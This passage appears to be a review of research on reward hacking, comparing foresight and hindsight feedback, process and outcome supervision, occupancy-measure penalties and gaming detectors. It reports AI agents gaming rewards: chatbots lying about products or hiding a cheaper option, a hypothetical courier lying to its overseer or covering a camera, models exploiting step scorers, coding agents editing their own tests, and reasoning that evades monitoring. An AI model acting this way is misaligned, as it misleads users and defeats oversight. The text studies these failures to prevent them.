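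| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the outcome, so their first ratings would have been a poor guide for choosing between them. This is stronger evidence than the simulations because real people judged the chatbots. But participants chose from a short menu of questions and received prepared answers, which gave them little chance to catch a false claim. The training also used only simulated evaluators, although in a separate check these evaluators' preferences matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios.

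### Persuasion within a step and plans across steps

Farquhar and colleagues classify the flattery that RLHS aims to prevent as single-step gaming, and point to their loan experiment as a case where judging by results brings back multi-step gaming. For future systems with superhuman abilities, they expect it to be safer to keep foresight feedback and deal with single-step gaming by other means, such as tools that help overseers judge better.

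The courier example illustrates both problems. Suppose the courier tells its overseer that nothing grows along the garden wall, and she believes it. She then forecasts a harmless 3-step route worth 7. A simulation using the camera would show the crushed flowers, unless the courier had covered the camera. The table shows how the courier's first action scores under each kind of feedback.

| First action | With the overseer's forecast | With the simulated camera score |
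|---|---|---|
| Take the road | 6 | 6 |
| Cover the camera | 5 | 7 |
| Head for the wall | 7 | −1 |

The courier lies about the wall and crushes the flowers there when it gets foresight feedback, but covers the camera and crushes the flowers in the bed when it gets hindsight feedback.

Neither paper tested its method against the problem the other paper studies. The shopping chatbots couldn't tamper with the simulated outcomes, which the researchers based on accurate product data. In the MONA experiments, the step scores came from a fixed program or a table of numbers, and the researchers didn't test whether an agent could persuade a human overseer to approve a bad action.

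One failure in the RLHS experiments does resemble what Farquhar and colleagues worry about. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a suitable one for 950 dollars and didn't mention another for 770. The simulated outcome covered only the dishwasher she bought, so she never learned of the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight this limited might still encourage a chatbot to conceal information about prices.

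The problems with immediate feedback could also affect MONA, which relies on the evaluator's foresight much as training a chatbot on ratings of single responses does. However, the evaluators in the shopping task saw only the conversation. An overseer who could look up the product data would know that the television's resolution wasn't specified, and could reject the false claim without waiting for the purchase. Better information might therefore remove much of the advantage of hindsight in this task, though it would help less where nobody can look up the consequences.

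### An experiment that includes both threats

Researchers could test both problems with a shopping assistant that works in two steps. It would first write a checklist for judging the purchase later, and then advise the customer. It could game the first step by leaving her main requirement off the checklist, and the second by lying about a product. The researchers would measure true utility from the full product data, which they would not use to compute the reward.

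Researchers could compare foresight feedback with hindsight feedback, training the assistant with each kind either on one step at a time or on the total for both steps. If both papers are right, assistants trained on foresight feedback will lie to the customer, while assistants whose approval for a checklist depends on the later results will write checklists that miss bad purchases.

A combined version could judge the checklist in foresight and the advice in hindsight, without letting the reward for the advice count towards the checklist. MONA allows this, because its immediate reward can depend on what a step produces, as it did when the coding agent's program was run against its tests. The assistant would then gain from a weak checklist only if it could persuade the overseer to approve it. The researchers should therefore run the experiment both with and without letting the assistant argue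 for its checklist, since Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent explain its action before approval can make single-step gaming more likely.

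## Scoring reasoning steps or final answers in language models

A language model that solves a maths problem usually writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Developers can reward only the final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or score each step of the reasoning, which is called process supervision. The choice resembles the one between rewarding outcomes and rewarding actions, but here the "outcome" is itself something the model writes, not an effect on the world. If a chatbot recommends a medicine, outcome supervision scores the recommendation, while a reward based on effects in the world would depend on whether the patient recovers. The difference is small in maths, because a correct answer is usually all that developers want and a program can check it.

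*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling with a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. With x as the numerator, 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. Suppose a model fails to double the 7, finds x = 7, and then doubles that result without justification to get 14. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, while process supervision marks the faulty step as wrong.

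### From Uesato and colleagues to DeepSeek-R1

Uesato and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school maths in 2022. Lightman and colleagues report that both led to similar final performance, but that process supervision made models less likely to reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, far more human feedback and harder problems from the MATH dataset. A model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, a reward model picked the one it rated highest, and the researchers checked that solution's final answer. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed instead of training it on either kind of score.

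To train the process-supervised reward model, people labelled each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. The reward model learned to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. For example, five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, but if one step drops to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16. The outcome-supervised reward model learned from 100 solutions per problem, which a program labelled by checking the final answers.

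The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and fell further behind the process-supervised model as the number of candidate solutions grew. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process-supervised model scored 72.9 percent, the outcome-supervised model scored 63.8 percent, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3 percent.

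This comparison is hard to interpret because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome-supervised model had about ten times as many, but the researchers had picked the process-supervised model's solutions for human labelling because they were wrong but convincing. They therefore ran a second experiment in which the large process-supervised model replaced the human labellers and scored identical sets of solutions to train smaller reward models. Process supervision did better at every dataset size. Outcome supervision also improved when the large model checked whether solutions were correct, since it could reject right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Part of outcome supervision's disadvantage therefore came from a poor check of the outcome.

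Even so, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, learned directly from outcome supervision. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) explain in *VeriGate* that this approach is generally appealing because checking answers requires no separate reward model, which makes training efficient and relatively stable, and because the reward stays tied to correctness. A model that scores steps has its own biases and blind spots, and a policy trained on its scores can exploit them. Lightman and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal this problem, because the model writing the solutions never learned from the scores.

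### How much data each kind of supervision needs

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that training a model on one score per solution requires only a limited amount of extra data compared with training it on a score for every step, if the data cover enough situations. This holds even though a single score gives less information.

In their model, a fixed policy π₀ produces n runs of H steps each. With process supervision, the developers see the true reward r(s, a) for every step. With outcome supervision, they see only the run's total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

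The developers have a finite set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. They pick the candidate r̂ whose totals have the smallest sum of squared differences from the observed totals. They can then use r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards and continue as with process supervision.

The theorem concerns the error in the value that r̂ gives to any policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ, this error is at most a constant times

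H^(3/2) √(C log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here |𝓡| is the number of candidate functions, and C is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often π₀ does. If π often takes actions that rarely appear in the data, C is large and the guarantee is weak.

Earlier analyses of outcome supervision often relied on the same kind of ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Suppose a run has 10 steps, the state at each step is the same regardless of earlier actions, and π₀ chooses between two actions with equal probability. A policy that always takes the first action takes it twice as often as π₀ at each step, so C = 2. But π₀ produces that sequence only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs on average, so the trajectory ratio is 1,024.

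The smaller ratio is enough even though errors in r̂ can cancel. For example, r̂ could overrate the first half of a run and underrate the second half by the same amount, and still get the total right. But many runs pass through the same state by different routes. If the error before that state varied from route to route, the error after it couldn't cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong. Errors that always cancel must therefore depend only on the state where the halves meet, much like potential-based shaping, so they do no harm.

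Jia and colleagues extend the result to people's choices between whole trajectories, assuming these choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound then includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible returns.

Because of the factor H^(3/2), the developers need 2³ = 8 times as many runs to keep the same bound when runs become twice as long. For one algorithm, Jia and colleagues also compare the bounds for the two kinds of supervision. The bound for outcome supervision requires about H³ times as much data, or about 1,000 times as much for a solution of 10 steps. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that anyone needs that much extra data, and Jia and colleagues leave the gap as an open question.

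The result is also less useful for language models than for robots. When a model writes text, the state normally includes everything it has written so far, so once two solutions differ, they never reach the same state again. The ratio C for the last step is then calculated over whole solutions, and in the coin-tossing example it would be 1,024 again. The same ratio applies to process supervision, so the comparison between process and outcome supervision still holds, but both guarantees are weak for long texts.

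Above all, the theorem assumes that the scores are correct. It puts an upper limit on how much data developers need to learn the true reward from true totals. More data won't correct a checking program that accepts wrong answers or a labeller who approves faulty steps, just as it won't correct mistaken preferences. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that either kind of supervision is harder to game than the other.

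### Turning final answers into step scores

Because human labels are expensive, developers often calculate step scores from final answers. They take a partial solution that ends with the step and have a model μ finish it many times. The share of right answers estimates Q(s, a) for μ. Subtracting V(s), the share when μ continues from just before the step, gives the step's advantage.

Jia and colleagues prove that the exact advantage of any policy μ works as a step reward. If J_A(π) is the value of a policy when its rewards are these advantages, then

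J_A(π) = J(π) − J(μ)

J(μ) is the same whichever policy the developers are evaluating, so ranking policies by their total advantage gives the same order as ranking them by the true reward. Ranking them by total Q may give a different order, because each step's Q includes expected future success and the total counts that success repeatedly.

The proof uses a two-step example, which we can illustrate with a model that first chooses between algebra and estimation, then works carefully or carelessly. Algebra always gives the right answer when done carefully and never when done carelessly. Estimation gives the right answer two times in three when done carefully and half the time when done carelessly. The model μ, which finishes partial solutions, works carelessly and chooses algebra when it starts from the beginning.

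| Solution | Chance of a right answer | Total of Q scores | Total of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Estimation, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Estimation, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |
| Algebra, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A model trained on the Q scores learns to estimate, because the scores for estimating add up to 7/6 and those for careful algebra add up to only 1. It then gets a third of its answers wrong. Choosing algebra scores 0 only because μ would then do the algebra wrong. The advantages add up to the true chances of success, so a model trained on them learns careful algebra.

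Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state a general condition for when step rewards are safe in this sense. Let h be everything that has happened so far. Maximising the total of the step rewards always preserves the best final outcome exactly when, for every h,

(actions that maximise the step rewards from h onwards) ⊆ (actions that maximise the expected outcome from h)

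The sizes of the rewards don't matter as long as this condition holds. In the example, the Q scores violate it at the start, where estimation maximises the step rewards but only algebra maximises the chance of a right answer. A tie in step rewards between estimation and algebra would also violate it, since nothing would then stop the model from estimating.

Even the advantages violate the condition if the developers give later scores too little weight. If the second step's score counts β times as much as the first's, careful algebra gets a total of β and careful estimation gets 1/2 + β/6, so algebra's total is higher only when β is greater than 0.6.

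Wu and colleagues tested the effect of this weight by training small models to identify a hidden label. Before answering, the models could call tools that gave noisy evidence, with a penalty for each call. The task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best policy exactly. Models rewarded for the final result came closest to that policy. Models rewarded only for each call's immediate gain in certainty, minus the penalty, came closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. As the researchers gave later step scores more weight, the models moved towards the best policy. In the test situations, violations of the condition disappeared once the weight reached somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, and the models' behaviour hardly changed at higher weights. The difference between final and one-step rewards also appeared when the researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model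 on the task in ordinary English.

The condition nearly restates what developers want. Checking it requires knowing which actions lead to the best outcome, and developers rarely know this in realistic tasks. Wu and colleagues also wrote the scoring rules by hand, and they acknowledge that their results don't show how well training would work if a learned step scorer made errors.

### Letting a checked answer gate the step scores

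Agrawal, Liu and Huang propose using step scores only where final answers can't guide training. They start from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and a program checks the answers. Training then makes solutions that score above the group's average more likely. If every solution in the group fails, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the reward. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts will fail all 8 attempts in a group of 8 about 85 percent of the time.

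Their method, VeriGate, has a simple rule for each group:

- If some answers are right and others wrong, it uses only the checked answers, as GRPO does.
- If all the answers are wrong, it uses scores from a model trained to judge reasoning steps.
- If all the answers are right, it leaves the step scores out.

When VeriGate uses step scores, it credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the solution, so a step gets more credit if good steps follow it. It then subtracts the group's average credit and divides by the standard deviation.

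Agrawal and colleagues trained two small Qwen models and tested them on six sets of maths problems. The table gives average accuracy across the six sets for the model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Checked answers only (Dr. GRPO, a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Step scores multiplied into one score per solution | 10.0% |
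| The same multiplied score, used only when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves accuracy by about 20 percent for this model and 12 percent for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures average the relative gains on each set, so sets where the models rarely succeed count heavily. On one set of 30 problems, the larger model went from 6.67 to 10 percent, which is equivalent to solving one more problem but counts as a gain of about 50 percent. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model and by 1.6 points, from 42.0 to 43.6 percent, for the larger one.

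The gate seems to matter more than the way VeriGate distributes credit. Adding it to the crude multiplied score raised accuracy from 10.0 to 26.7 percent. The corrected version of GRPO, which uses no step scores, came within about a point of VeriGate, so the step scores added little in this experiment.

Step scores used alone were easy to game. On especially hard problems, the multiplied score rose quickly during training while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. One model laid out a geometry problem in neat numbered steps and earned a high score, but got the answer wrong because of a basic error. Models trained on the multiplied score averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but 0.03 from a second step scorer. VeriGate's models averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. This suggests that VeriGate's models had learned less about exploiting one particular scorer, although both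 groups still gave correct answers less than 2 percent of the time.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a trick gains nothing under VeriGate if it raises every step's credit by the same amount across the whole group. But a trick that appears in only some solutions still makes them look better than the rest. And because credit is summed over the remaining steps, a trick that adds a little to every step's score still favours longer solutions.

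### Keeping reasoning checkable and keeping it honest

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has safety advantages as well as better accuracy. It is easier to interpret, and it directly rewards a model for following reasoning that people endorse. With outcome supervision, a model can learn any method that produces accepted answers, including one that nobody understands or would approve of.

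This argument applies only when the scores reflect a person's judgement of the step. A score based on how often μ goes on to reach the right answer rewards any step that helps, even if a person can't follow it. MONA rules out such scores because they depend on results. Human scores also have the usual drawback of approval. For example, Lightman and colleagues' labellers could mark a technically valid step as neutral if they thought it was a poor suggestion.

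One argument against scoring reasoning steps is that it can make models harder to monitor. Developers read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is planning to cheat, which works only if the writing reflects how the model reaches its decisions. Rewarding reasoning for how it looks can teach the model to write what graders like while reaching its answer in some other way.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, to keep models from learning to evade monitoring. Graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood mostly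 agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. The harm may therefore depend on how much of the training rewards the reasoning and on what the graders look for.

VeriGate conflicts with OpenAI's recommendation because its step scorer has to read the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues' method puts no such training pressure on the model that writes the solutions, because it only chooses among finished solutions. Developers who want to train on step scores could instead ask for a worked solution as part of the answer, score its steps, and leave the reasoning before it ungraded. People could then check the worked solution and still monitor the ungraded reasoning, but nothing would reward the model for keeping that reasoning understandable to people.

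## Limiting how far an agent exploits a flawed reward

Since any reward may have flaws, designers also need to limit how far an agent exploits them. Ideally they would use an unhackable proxy, which never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. But Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only when it and the true reward rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Neither exception helps designers much, because a proxy that ranks every policy correctly already captures everything they want, and an agent learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every policy.

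### Why randomising exposes the flaw

Suppose the courier can take the road, the flower bed, or a 3-step path beside the bed. On the path, it crushes flowers one time in four. The path's true return is 10 − 3 − 2 = 5, with the 2 subtracted for the risk to the flowers. The designers overestimate that risk and subtract 5 instead.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 6 | 6 |
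| Path | 5 | 2 |
| Flower bed | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between road and flower bed | 3 | 3 |

The proxy ranks the three routes correctly, but it wrongly ranks the coin toss above the path. Any error in the spacing between policies' values allows a reversal like this, because a policy that randomises between two others can have any value between theirs.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite list of policies always has a useful unhackable proxy, provided at least two of them differ in how often they visit states and take actions. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that rarely randomise, doesn't help, because both sets still contain a continuous range of policies.

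The theorem applies whether the reward scores actions or outcomes. In a fixed environment, designers can convert a reward on next states into a reward on actions without changing any policy's value, and the converted form is enough for the proof. The theorem also covers rewards learned from preferences if they give each step a number. It does not cover rewards on whole trajectories unless designers record the relevant history in the state.

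Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, since it also treats reversals as hacking when complex behaviour has a low proxy value but a high true value, such as an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that, to prevent hacking, designers have to restrict the available policies, limit optimisation or give up optimising a reward altogether.

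### Penalising changed actions or changed visits

The usual way to limit optimisation is to start from a trusted policy, π₀, and penalise the agent for departing from it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, π₀ is the language model before this training. Developers usually measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities:

KL(s) = Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)]

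Designers can measure how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from a reference policy's in each state, average this difference over the states the new policy visits, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead proposes penalising changes in the occupancy measure, which is how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. Designers who have chosen between rewarding actions and rewarding outcomes therefore face a similar choice when they design the safeguard.

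The difference matters when small changes accumulate. Suppose the courier works for 100 steps beside a rare plant that won't grow back if crushed. The trusted policy has a 0.01 percent chance of crushing it at each step, and the trained policy has a 1 percent chance. The trained policy's chance of crushing it within 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

| | Trusted policy | Trained policy |
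|---|---|---|
| Chance of crushing the plant at each step | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance of having crushed it after 100 steps | 1% | 63% |
| Share of steps that begin with it crushed | 0.5% | 37% |

At any one step, the two policies still behave almost identically. To compare the penalties, let m be the trained policy's occupancy measure and m₀ the trusted policy's, each scaled to add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence is

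χ² = Σ (m − m₀)² / m₀

This formula gives about 27 when applied to the states in the example, where the plant is either intact or crushed. It averages only about 0.6 when applied to the action probabilities at each step, assuming both policies act alike once the plant is crushed.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulation of diabetes treatment. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the proxy mainly rewarded reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the trusted policy at each step took similar actions, but it often left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

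They also prove that no action-based penalty from a very broad family can guarantee that the agent does at least as well as the trusted policy. In their construction, a rare action moves the agent permanently from a good state to a bad one that the proxy scores higher. The new policy doubles the probability of this action. If the action is rare enough and the run long enough, the penalty for this change is negligible, but the share of time spent in the good state falls from about a half to about a third.

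### A lower bound on the true reward

Limiting visits works only if the proxy is reasonably accurate where the trusted policy goes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a correlated proxy as one whose correlation with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that π₀ visits:

r = E₀[(R_proxy − mean) / σ_proxy × (R_true − mean) / σ_true] > 0

The average E₀, the means and the standard deviations σ are all defined over steps taken by the trusted policy, π₀. Outside those steps, the proxy can be wrong by any amount. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than π₀.

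Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary human driving. In a traffic simulation, an agent optimising average speed used the self-driving cars it controlled to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation between average speed and short commutes in ordinary driving gave no information about what would happen when cars did.

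The definition also covers learned rewards. If, on the trusted policy's steps, a learned reward's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then its correlation with the true reward, r, is at least 1 − ε. An error of 10 percent of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. This holds only if the error is measured against the true reward, and an evaluator's systematic mistakes would still lower the correlation.

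Let G_proxy be the trained policy's gain over π₀ in average proxy reward per step, measured in units of σ_proxy, and let G_true be the corresponding gain in true reward. If the trained policy never does anything that π₀ never does, then

G_true ≥ (1/r) [G_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π₀, then subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visits can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ², so any larger gain in the proxy must come with a gain in the true reward.

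Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.44, the true reward rises by at least (1 − 0.6 × 1.2) / 0.8 = 0.35 standard deviations. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the trained policy may be worse than π₀.

Maximising the bound is equivalent to maximising

J(π, R_proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²)

A more accurate proxy therefore needs a smaller penalty. To estimate the divergence, Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the agent's steps from the trusted policy's, then subtract more reward for steps that look less like the trusted policy's.

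The penalty would discourage the courier from covering the camera even if nobody had thought of that trick, as long as the trusted policy never covers cameras. It would work against other multi-step gaming for the same reason. But it would also discourage the courier from using a newly discovered gate, however good the route. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example in which some policy improves on π₀ under both rewards without doing anything new, but no policy has a positive bound.

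The trusted policy is also the standard for success. If the trusted policy often crushes flowers, a new policy that crushes slightly fewer doesn't count as reward hacking, even if it does so through a trick the designers would reject.

### Results in five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control, language model training and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. In the tomato task, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appeared watered. In every task, the policy trained on the proxy without a penalty earned much less true reward than the trusted policy.

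The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence, so they differ only in what they compare.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
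| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same penalty | Not tested |

In the glucose task, penalising visits achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward, while penalising actions achieved none. In the tomato task, penalising visits did better than training on the true reward, while penalising actions improved only slightly on the trusted policy. In the traffic task, both penalties worked about equally well. In the pandemic task, penalising visits achieved only about 11 percent of the possible improvement, so the policy avoided reward hacking but was still far from what the designers wanted.

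With the chi-squared divergence, a penalty on visited states alone did better than the combined penalty on states and actions in the pandemic task (−10.68), but it barely improved on the trusted policy in the traffic task (−2.18). The traffic result may be weak because the reward there depends partly on acceleration, while the guarantee for the state-only penalty assumes that the reward doesn't depend on actions.

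Chi-squared divergence usually did as well as or better than KL divergence, and it penalises unfamiliar behaviour much more strongly. If the agent does something 100 times as often as π₀, each occurrence adds 99 to the chi-squared average but only log 100 = 4.6 to the KL average. But the difference was small in the language model task, with medians of 16.94 and 16.81.

These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report each method's results at the penalty strength that did best on the true reward. Designers who lack the true reward can't choose the strength this way or calculate r exactly.

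### When the two penalties coincide

For a language model that gives one response to each prompt, penalising actions and penalising visits are the same, whether the penalty uses KL or chi-squared divergence. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. Training doesn't change which prompts arrive, so it can only change the probabilities of the responses.

Developers can also treat each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate action. The state is then the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the two penalties still coincide for KL divergence if the environment is deterministic and the action penalty is a discounted sum over the tokens. Their proof for this case doesn't cover chi-squared divergence.

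Few other environments meet these conditions. The courier, for example, can reach the same spot by several routes, and its actions can have random results. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for language models too, once developers train them over several turns of conversation or with tools. The success of action-based penalties in training chatbots is therefore weak evidence that such penalties would restrain an agent that acts over many steps.

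### Preparing for the worst true reward

The bound holds for every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, but it isn't the best possible bound. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst true reward consistent with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible against it:

max over π of min over R of J(π, R)

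Here R ranges over all rewards whose correlation with the proxy is r on the trusted policy's steps, with a fixed mean and variance. Solving the inner problem gives

G_true ≥ r G_proxy − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − G_proxy²)

In the earlier example with r = 0.8, G_proxy = 1 and χ² = 1.44, this guarantees a gain of 0.40 instead of 0.35. With χ² = 4, the bound is −0.24 instead of −0.25. The improvement is modest. When the proxy rises, both bounds are positive under the same condition, G_proxy² > (1 − r²)χ², so the new method doesn't certify any additional policies as better than π₀. But it may choose a different policy with a larger guaranteed gain.

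Liu and colleagues criticise the earlier method for relying on one fixed proxy and giving only a weak worst-case guarantee. They also found that the classifier that estimates the divergence had received too little training, so agents still did things the trusted policy had never done. Training it longer greatly reduced such behaviour and improved the method's worst-case results.

In the same five tasks, the new method achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier one and competitive true rewards. The worst-case result is unsurprising because the method optimises for it. The worst-case scores also leave out runs in which an agent did something the trusted policy never did. The correlation places no limit on the true reward in those runs, so the worst case could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues report separately how often this happened.

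A more informative test in the traffic and pandemic tasks used 1,000 randomly chosen rewards at each of several levels of correlation. The new method had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels, although each policy had been trained for only one.

Considering every consistent reward can make an agent too cautious, because many of those rewards are implausible. Liu and colleagues therefore tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration. Designers can see from the worst-case weights which features an agent could most easily sacrifice. This version did best when the worst-case rewards used only the features available in training, but its performance declined when those rewards included other features, while the general version's performance hardly changed. Designers who list the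 relevant features therefore risk leaving some out, just as they do when they list forbidden acts or valuable outcomes.

Both methods still need a trusted policy and an assumed correlation, r. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This avoids using the true reward, but the worst-case return itself depends on the assumed r, so a good return doesn't show that the assumption is correct. If the real correlation is lower than r, the guarantee may fail.

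### Detecting gaming directly

Designers who would rather penalise gaming itself need a detector. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors trained on a coding agent's successful gaming often miss failed attempts, while detectors trained on the gaming behaviour itself catch both. When the agent could edit its own tests, detectors trained on successes scored a gaming attempt above honest work on the same problem 13 to 65 percent of the time, compared with at least 96 percent for detectors trained on behaviour. The gap was smaller when the tests were read-only.
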